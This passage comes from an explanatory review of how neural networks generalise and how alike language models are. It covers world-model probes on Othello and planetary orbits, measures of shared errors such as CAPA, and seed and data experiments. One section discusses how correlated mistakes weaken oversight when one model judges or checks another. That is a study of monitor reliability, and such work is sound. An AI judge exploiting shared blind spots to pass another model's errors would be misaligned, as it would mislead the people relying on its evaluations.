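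| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The LSTM had the highest scores on the line and the lowest in Othello, so a good score in one domain is weak evidence of a good score in another. Within Othello, though, networks with better scores also tended to be more accurate when they learned new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces. The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.96 across tasks.

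Vafa and colleagues also found that, in Othello, the networks were more likely to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. The Transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. The networks had apparently learned to group boards by their legal moves instead of by their full state, and they used that grouping in new tasks.

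### Planets without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe mainly to planetary motion. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits from their elliptical shape, whereas Isaac Newton explained them by a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation.

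The Newtonian state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. These vary continuously, so the researchers compared distances between predictions instead of counting matches. They created 100 datasets of 100 examples, each labelled with a different linear function of the state, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. For every pair of new inputs x and x′, they computed:

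I(x, x′) = −(average squared difference between a copy's predictions for x and x′)

A value near zero means that the copies treat the two inputs alike. The researchers calculated the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. They then grouped the pairs by the oracle's value and averaged the model's value within each group. The model's averages did not match the oracle's, as they would have if the model had generalised from the Newtonian state. The model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

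Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r². They summarised its predictions with a program that searches for short formulas. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When a learner with access to the true states made the predictions, the program found Newton's law all five times.

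Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They have strong evidence that it did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used five separate laws, because the samples came from the same fine-tuned model and a formula search can return different formulas for different samples of one messy function.

The failure also depended on how the researchers set up the task. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) note that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. Before training, the symbols for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from the model's internal code for each symbol had an R² of only 0.86, which they consider too inaccurate for computing distances, and therefore forces.

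The researchers trained new Transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise to the inputs to make the networks robust to their own errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. When it could use 100, they could recover the ellipse's dimensions from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it could use only two, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions. The networks that used more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so the better predictors encoded Kepler's ellipse more precisely than Newton's force.

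Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe, so these results don't show that the two-position network would pass it. As Vafa and colleagues argue, researchers may be able to read several descriptions of the state from a model's internal activity, but that doesn't reveal which one the model uses when it learns a new task.

### Which languages a network finds hard to learn

A different approach to inductive bias compares how well a network learns different kinds of data. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, proposed that networks learn a language more easily when nearby symbols are enough to predict the next one. Their measure, m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who sees only the m − 1 symbols before it:

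H = −Σ_c P(c) Σ_y P(y | c) log P(y | c)

Here c is a sequence of m − 1 symbols and y is the next symbol. The m-local entropy is a property of the language, and the network's bias appears in how its performance varies with this entropy.

Suppose one language consists of the strings aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb, all equally likely. A second consists of aaaa, abab, baba and bbbb, the same strings with their middle two letters swapped. Specifying a string takes two bits in either language. For m = 2, a reader sees only the previous letter. Ignoring where strings end, the next letter matches it five times out of six in the first language, leaving 0.65 bits of uncertainty. In the second, it matches only half the time, leaving 1 bit. A learner biased towards local patterns should therefore find the second language harder to learn.

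Someya and colleagues made 123 altered versions of about 200,000 sentences of English newspaper text by reversing the sentences or rearranging their words in fixed ways. Every rearrangement could be undone and kept the length of each sentence, so a perfect learner would predict every version equally well. They trained LSTMs and Transformers on each version and measured their loss on held-out text. With m = 4, local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss for both kinds of model.

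To check that this wasn't specific to English or to the rearrangements, Someya and colleagues generated artificial languages with 225 random finite-state machines, which produce symbols while moving between a limited number of internal states. They could calculate these languages' entropies exactly and subtract the unavoidable uncertainty from each network's loss. Languages with higher local entropy were again harder to learn, and the LSTM did better than the Transformer. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that more complex artificial languages might behave differently.

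Both designs had more trouble with the same kinds of language, so m-local entropy mainly describes a bias they share. It can help predict where both will learn poorly, but not where their answers will differ.

### Limits of the tests

Each test covers only the rules or properties that its designers chose. A score for shape against colour can't reveal a preference for size, and the inductive bias probe requires researchers to specify a world model in advance. Vafa and colleagues call this requirement a limitation for anyone trying to find out what a model uses. They could identify legal moves as a likely alternative in Othello because they already had that hypothesis.

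Limited access to models is another obstacle. The inductive bias probe and the extractability test require fine-tuning, and the studies of rule extrapolation and m-local entropy trained small networks from scratch, but researchers can often only prompt closed commercial models. Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the force experiment on three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each prompt, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems. Prompting also can't fully replace tests that involve training, because models can generalise differently from examples in a prompt than from examples in training, as Allen and colleagues note from earlier work.

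The results also lack a common scale, so a difference between shares of answers, a ratio of description lengths and a percentage of completed strings can't be combined into a distance between two models. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem even with a minor design change. They compared small Transformers that used one of two standard activation functions, the simple formulas a network applies to its internal signals. GeLU worked better for natural language and code, and ReLU worked better for mathematics.

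Yet in November 2026 they wrote, "We lack descriptors to precisely compare architectures beyond an empirical evaluation." Researchers can say that neural networks favour simple rules, but most measures of simplicity are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish one network design from another. To make a general comparison of two released models, researchers therefore have to start from the models' outputs, such as the mistakes they share or how well each compresses a text.

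## Measuring how often models make the same mistakes

The simplest way to compare two models' outputs is to count how often they give the same answer, but that count mostly reflects their accuracy. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy are both right on only 25%. Researchers who want to know whether models share mistakes have to measure how far agreement exceeds the level expected from accuracy alone.

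### Error consistency and CAPA

Error consistency, a measure from 2020, first served to compare image classifiers with people. It starts from c_obs, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, independent models would match in this way on a share c_exp of questions:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Error consistency is the excess over that level, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

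k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Independent models score 0, and models that fail on exactly the same questions score 1.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, objected that this counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, and that it ignores confidence. Their alternative, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula for the excess but redefines both quantities. Observed agreement becomes:

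c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) p₂(o)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. The sum is the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The expected level becomes:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

In this formula, p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the correct option, and n is the number of options. The last factor is the chance that two wrong answers match if models spread them evenly over the wrong options. If researchers know only which options the models chose, they give each chosen option a probability of 1, and p̄ is then the model's accuracy.

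Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and both are wrong on 15%. They are then both right on 75%, so c_obs for error consistency is 0.90. Since c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, error consistency is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, observed agreement for CAPA is 0.75 + 0.09 = 0.84. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, so CAPA is about 0.54.

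| Joint failures with the same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (even spread) | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

In the top row, wrong answers coincide no more often than they would if spread evenly across the wrong options. CAPA is still well above zero there because the models fail on the same questions. A positive CAPA can therefore come from models failing on the same questions, choosing the same wrong option, or both.

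CAPA also depends heavily on the models' confidence. For example, two models might always choose the same option on yes/no questions and be right 80% of the time. Their CAPA is 0.03 if they give each chosen option a probability of 0.6, but 0.53 if they give it 0.9, even though their answers are the same. The version that uses only the chosen options is safer for comparing a confident pair with a hesitant pair.

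### Two surveys of released models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
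| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
| Expected with an even spread | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs above the expected level | 100% | 97.5% |

The expected levels differ because most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options and the HELM questions have four.

In a regression that held the other features fixed, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, while HELM includes many proprietary models whose architecture is not public. The coefficients also imply that two models, each one standard deviation above average accuracy, shared a wrong answer more often than an average pair, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13 on HELM. Together, the features explained 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging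 Face and 61% on HELM.

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on two collections of hard questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which had at most 250 questions each.

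Goel and colleagues checked whether the trend depended on the measure. It also appeared in error consistency and in the version of CAPA that uses only chosen options, so growing confidence can't fully explain it. However, a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' probabilities stayed flat and varied widely. They prefer CAPA because the Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't adjust for accuracy. But they also say that more accurate models should look closer on that distance simply because they share more right answers, and the flat result doesn't quite fit that expectation.

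Goel and colleagues' results on the cause of this trend are preliminary. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow users' requests, than among base models. They suggest this may be because developers use similar instruction data. But this comparison used the full probabilities, and the instruction-tuned models were overconfident, which can raise CAPA by itself.

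They also concluded that a different network design may not make models much less alike, because a Falcon3 model with the Mamba design resembled the Falcon3 Transformer from the same developer. The same figures can also suggest that design does make a difference. The Mamba model's CAPA with Transformers from the Llama and Mistral families was less than half that of the Falcon3 Transformer, both for base models (for example, 0.017 against 0.042 with Llama) and for instruction-tuned ones (0.067 against 0.173). The comparison covers very few models, so it is weak evidence about network designs in general.

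### Other explanations for the convergence

Error consistency and CAPA both use a baseline in which every question is equally hard, so differences in difficulty alone can raise both scores. This is the only reason two runs of process A in the earlier worked example have an error consistency of 0.39. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by the share of models that answered them correctly and found that CAPA was nearly constant across groups, rising slightly on the hardest questions. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so their result doesn't show that similarity still rises with capability among questions of equal difficulty.

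Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together more than their overall skill would predict. Gaps in knowledge should create such groups, but the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, a marginal excess over what skill would predict remained, and it seemed to come from that small model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

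Kim and colleagues' measure considers only questions both models get wrong, which avoids the problem of difficulty, but tempting wrong options can still raise the score. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 15% and 10%. Two models that choose independently will pick the same wrong option 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which matches the HELM average. Real tests contain such options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

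Tempting wrong options could also make more accurate models share more of their errors. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in several languages, includes wrong options of graded plausibility. In Arabic, the type designed to be most tempting drew 34% of errors and random options drew 27%, and the gap was wider for more capable models. In Amharic, where the models performed near chance, errors were spread almost evenly. Better models rule out implausible options instead of guessing among all of them, so when two of them are both wrong, they will choose the same option more often, even if they have little else in common.

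Models may share a mistake because a question has a misleading option, but that option may mislead them all because they rely on the same heuristic. The two explanations therefore partly overlap, and a user who trusts the models' agreement will be misled either way. Still, a high rate of shared mistakes can reflect the questions and the whole population of models without showing that any two models are especially alike.

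Tasks without answer options avoid the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates. Across four datasets, the errors of different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave five commercial systems 500 everyday calculations and found that their failures on the same questions correlated at about 0.40 to 0.65. The types of error often differed, so these correlations reflect shared failures more than identical mistakes. Strict scoring may have contributed, since an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a calculator's displayed rounding.

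### When the answer key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong and two models both give the true answer, the test records a shared mistake. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found clear cases of this in an early study of 37 models on MMLU-Pro, which has more than 12,000 questions. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, each with ten options. If the models had chosen wrong options at random, the most popular wrong option on each question would have drawn about 23% of the models. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%.

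All 37 models gave the same answer to one question and were marked wrong, and 36 of them did so on six more. In six of these seven questions, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, though Bradley considers such flaws rare in the test as a whole.

Wrong answer keys can make models' errors look more similar as the models improve, even if the number of wrong keys stays the same. Suppose a four-option test has the wrong key for 2% of its questions, and two models make independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options. If both have a true accuracy of 60%, they will appear to give the same wrong answer in 35% of joint failures, close to the 33% expected by chance. At 90% accuracy, this rises to 68%, because most of their apparent joint failures are now questions that both answered correctly.

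Subjective labels cause a similar problem. In a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions and correlated the models' deviations from human ratings. The correlation averaged about 0.65 for pairs of models from different companies. But both models' deviations are measured from the same human rating, so they share any quirk of the human rater. If two models and a person all rate with independent noise of the same size, the models' deviations will correlate at 0.5 even though the models have no errors in common.

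Still, bad labels don't explain all shared mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. This is reassuring for small models, which make many genuine errors, but less so for the most accurate models.

### Models with a common origin

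Models with different names may also have a common origin. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, but a match this close is hard to explain without one. They also found a 97% match between two Llama models, one of which was known to build on the other.

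Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer. This excludes openly related models, but not undisclosed copies or models trained on another company's outputs. Near-total agreement on errors can reveal a copy, but the effects of partly shared training data are hard to distinguish from independent convergence. The cause of the agreement makes little difference to someone choosing a second model to check the first, but it matters a great deal for the claim that capability itself makes models more alike.

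The evidence that models share mistakes is therefore strong, but the evidence that greater capability makes their mistakes converge is weaker. A better test would compare models of different abilities on questions of similar difficulty with audited answers, and adjust for how tempting each wrong option is.

### Shared errors in newer models

Most of the models in these surveys are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three more recent models from different companies. Each model judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a dataset with reference labels. Because there were only two options, models that were wrong on the same pair had chosen the same wrong response.

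The three judges were 91% to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had an average accuracy of 66% and an error correlation of 0.20. For three Gemini models, the figures were 87% and 0.42. Errors were about as strongly correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company.

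Difficulty, as measured by the open-weight models' errors, didn't explain the result. Adjusting for it changed the average correlation between frontier models only from 0.465 to 0.467. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.38. To test whether reinforcement learning might be responsible, Hossain and colleagues used it to fine-tune three small open-weight models. The models' errors became slightly less correlated, so this training alone did not reproduce the pattern.

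Wrong labels are harder to rule out as a cause of correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, and the error correlation among open-weight judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges already made so many errors that the flipped labels added little. Suppose that 5% of the original labels were wrong, and that highly accurate judges made independent errors on 3.3% of pairs. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and the apparent errors of any two judges would correlate at about 0.56 and coincide 7.5 times as often as they would if they were independent.

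That many bad labels could produce nearly the same figures, but this calculation doesn't show that RewardBench contains them. Bad labels could also help explain why the correlation between frontier judges' errors and open-weight judges' errors was only 0.07, since the open-weight judges' genuine errors would outnumber the bad labels. An audit of the pairs that all three frontier judges got "wrong" would help determine whether bad labels explain these results.

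Two other studies offer weaker evidence of the same pattern. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on false statements more often than chance would predict on all three datasets. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, using a baseline that preserved how often each model chose each wrong option. The comparison lacked statistical power because there were as few as 12 questions that both models missed. Average confidence in the shared mistakes was high, at about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude.

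### Why model judges favour similar models

Shared mistakes distort evaluations in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its own answers as the key. A model's score is then simply its rate of agreement with the judge, and the distortion is:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

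In the worked example, the judge and the model it scores are both 80% accurate. They give the same wrong answer on 9% of questions, and the model is right where the judge is wrong on 5%, so the judge scores the model at 84%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and underrated models more accurate than themselves.

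Goel and colleagues tested how well models judge whether free-text answers are right without seeing a reference answer. Nine judges graded 39 models on 8,707 questions. Similarity was measured separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Across models, the correlation between a judge's scores and its CAPA similarity to the models averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

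Much of that 0.84 reflects accuracy, because good models tend both to resemble a good judge and to deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all remained statistically significant. They call the remaining effect affinity bias, by analogy with recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge can produce this effect without favoring a familiar style. If it wrongly marks an answer as correct, it will do so for any model, and models similar to the judge give that answer more often. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes only part of the distortion.

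### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Many requests have no single right answer. For these, researchers can't count shared mistakes, but they can measure how similar different models' responses are. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests, such as asking for a metaphor about time. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings.

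The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means two responses' embeddings point in the same direction. Some responses shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang, Chai and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' outputs may be the cause, but they couldn't check this for proprietary models.

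A similarity score of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. Responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they differ in topic as well as in ideas, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues acknowledge that they are not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study had a matched set of human responses, so we can't tell whether people's answers are more varied than models' answers.

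Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the best-known example, metaphors about time, which Jiang, Chai and colleagues had described as forming two groups, around rivers and weavers. In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but only 13.6% mentioned a weaver, and many less common images made up the rest. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, but the responses beyond the river image were still more varied than the original description implied.

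### Compression as a measure of diversity

Two models can express the same idea in differently organised text, and those differences might reflect how the models work. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested whether such differences predict shared mistakes on other tasks. Tieman and Markou collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to the same 100 requests that Jiang, Chai and colleagues had used. They compared the responses using a data compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting its regularities.

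If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, their normalised compression distance is:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes and y to 500. If the texts share no patterns, the joined text takes about 900 bytes and the distance is 1. If the compressor can reuse patterns from x to compress y, the joined text may take only 600 bytes, giving a distance of 0.4.

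This distance also reflects how often each character appears, so Tieman and Markou added a control. They shuffled the bytes of every response, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. For each request, they used a regression to predict the original distances between models from the shuffled ones, and took the actual distance minus the predicted one as their measure of diversity. A positive value means that two models organise text more differently than their character frequencies would predict.

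They then compared the models on ten benchmarks, with up to five answers per model to each question. For every pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one was wrong. In the earlier four-option example, this would be 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. They corrected this rate for chance, using the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how likely models were to choose each wrong option. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of the leaderboard surveys, but the correction still treats questions as equally difficult.

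Models that organised text more differently shared fewer mistakes. After controlling for the models' accuracy and the difference in meaning between their responses, the average partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The association was negative on all ten benchmarks, though the interval excluded zero on only four of them. It was strongest on two tests of expert knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA-Diamond (−0.340).

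Difference in meaning, the kind of measure used in *Artificial Hivemind*, did not predict shared mistakes on its own. Its correlation with them was −0.019 after controlling for accuracy, with an interval that included zero. The corrected rate of shared mistakes hardly changed, from 0.141 for the pairs with the smallest difference in meaning to 0.139 for those with the largest. For the compression measure, the rate fell from 0.167 to 0.086.

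Ordinary writing predicted errors on unrelated tests, but this result can't show why. Two models might write alike and err alike because they learned from the same data, because one learned from the other's outputs, or because their developers used similar fine-tuning. The main analysis did not control for the models' developers. The square of −0.216 is about 0.05, so the compression measure accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls.

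The direction of the result also depends on the processing. Without the shuffled control, greater compression distance was associated with slightly more shared mistakes (+0.101 after controlling for accuracy). The corrected measure has a rank correlation of 0.789 with difference in meaning, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as observational and leave open whether choosing models that are far apart would improve a group's performance. Finding out which differences between models change their mistakes would require altering one part of training at a time.

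## Which training choices change how a language model generalises

Researchers test which differences between models matter by changing one part of training at a time: the random seed, the training data, the network design, the optimiser (the procedure that uses errors to update the weights), the training objective or the fine-tuning. Each choice may change a model's score on familiar data, the rule it applies to unfamiliar data, or both.

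Many of these experiments measure only loss or accuracy, which don't reveal which rule a model has learned, because a model may score better by applying the same rule more precisely. A change of rule can be detected only with questions where the candidate rules give different answers, like the mixed reviews in the toy example.

### Random seeds and the rule for forming questions

In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, changing only the random seed. On familiar sentence pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped subject and object, like the earlier example of the lawyer and the judge, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relied entirely on word overlap would score 0%.

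Those runs all started from the same pretrained BERT. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small Transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit the training examples. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary.

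| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

All the question-forming examples in training were of the first kind, so a model could score 100% on familiar data with either rule. On statements of the second kind, the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule scores 0%. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 six-layer models on the same mix of sentences, and most scored 100% on these statements while some scored 0%. The models also formed two clusters when the researchers measured loss, so the split was not just a result of marking each answer right or wrong.

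An average over seeds hides this pattern. Suppose each statement of the second kind has two possible answers, and average accuracy on them is 80%. If each run gets its own random fifth of the statements wrong, any two runs disagree on about 32% of them (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). But if four fifths of the runs use the hierarchical rule and the rest use the linear one, about 32% of pairs disagree on every statement and the other 68% never disagree, so comparing only two runs can miss the split entirely.

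### Seeds in larger language models

Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, however, was generally consistent across random seeds in one study. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had between 14 million and 410 million weights, and the seed determined both their initial weights and the makeup of their training batches. The only two outliers were runs at 410 million weights that had sudden spikes in their training loss.

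The individual answers were less stable. On two science tests, van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained with different seeds using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option on about 62% of questions. But small models guess a lot, so this disagreement doesn't show that they follow different rules.

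Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the same models' predictions during training. For each piece of text, they measured how far two models' probabilities p and q for the next word (or part of a word) w were apart, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

This is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Averaged over pairs of seeds and many pieces of text, it passed through four phases:

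| Training steps | What the models are learning | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; all words are about equally probable | Little change |
| 16 to 256 | How common each word is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Further improvements | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models |

The models improved steadily throughout, so in the third phase their predictions got better while becoming less alike. The smallest models differed about as much at the end of training as at the start. Models differed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives, while their predictions of words such as "the" converged. The passages came from held-out parts of the models' own training collection, so these differences appeared on the same kind of text they were trained on.

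Differences in accuracy were larger on unfamiliar questions. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) fine-tuned Pythia models on facts about invented people, cities and countries. They then asked questions that required combining two facts about a person, using people for whom the models had learned each fact only separately. Accuracy ranged across seeds from 0.21 to 0.32 in models with 160 million weights, and from 0.30 to 0.54 in models with 410 million. The two runs with loss spikes could account for part of the range at the larger size, but no run at the smaller size stood out in that way. The wider range at 410 million makes it risky to assume that seeds matter less as models grow, despite the faster reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues observed.

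Yang and Park investigated the cause in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, while the unfamiliar test questions mixed the two groups. Although the models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only two of the 15 best models were in the tenth with the lowest pretraining loss.

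The models differed in how they represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's predictions instead left accuracy at 0.07. The models already shared the same top prediction 81% of the time, and this training slightly increased their agreement. Two models can therefore agree on most familiar predictions and still learn a new task very differently. Imitating internal activity also worked in Pythia, raising the worst 160-million-weight model from 0.222 to 0.403.

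In the largest seed experiment here, Zhao and colleagues took 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained each copy further on news mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near 0% on the MMLU test because they failed to answer in the right format, and the others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained on the same mix all scored around or above 25%. Because the mix included questions like those in the test, the experiment shows clustered scores on a familiar skill.

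A seed can also have a lasting effect that has no known connection to rules. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained networks in *Transformers Are Born Biased*. One untrained GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights predicted the same token (a word or word fragment), out of about 50,000, after 10.2% of the sequences. With a different seed, the network favoured a different token. Traces of these preferences survive training, and Li and colleagues used them to tell apart models that differ only in their initial weights.

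### How the training data decide the rule

In the question-forming experiments, models practised both turning statements into questions and copying statements unchanged. The copied statements could have any structure. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the copied statements and trained models with 50 random seeds on each mix.

The study compared right-branching sentences with centre-embedded ones. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end and the main verb stays close to its subject. In a centre-embedded sentence, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a clause separates the subject from its verb. To predict the verb, a model has to keep track of which noun is the subject.

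All the models scored 100% on familiar questions. When the copied sentences were all right-branching, or there were none, no model learned the hierarchical rule, whatever its random seed. When they were all centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. Two rules fit the training data equally well, and copied sentences contain no information about how to form a question. They still changed which rule the models preferred.

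A second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present, gave a similar result. For "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the linear rule matches the verb to the nearest noun and gives "smile", while the hierarchical rule matches it to the subject and gives "smiles". When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most seeds did worse than chance on right-branching sentences where the rules conflicted. As the share rose to 50%, most seeds came to apply the hierarchical rule.

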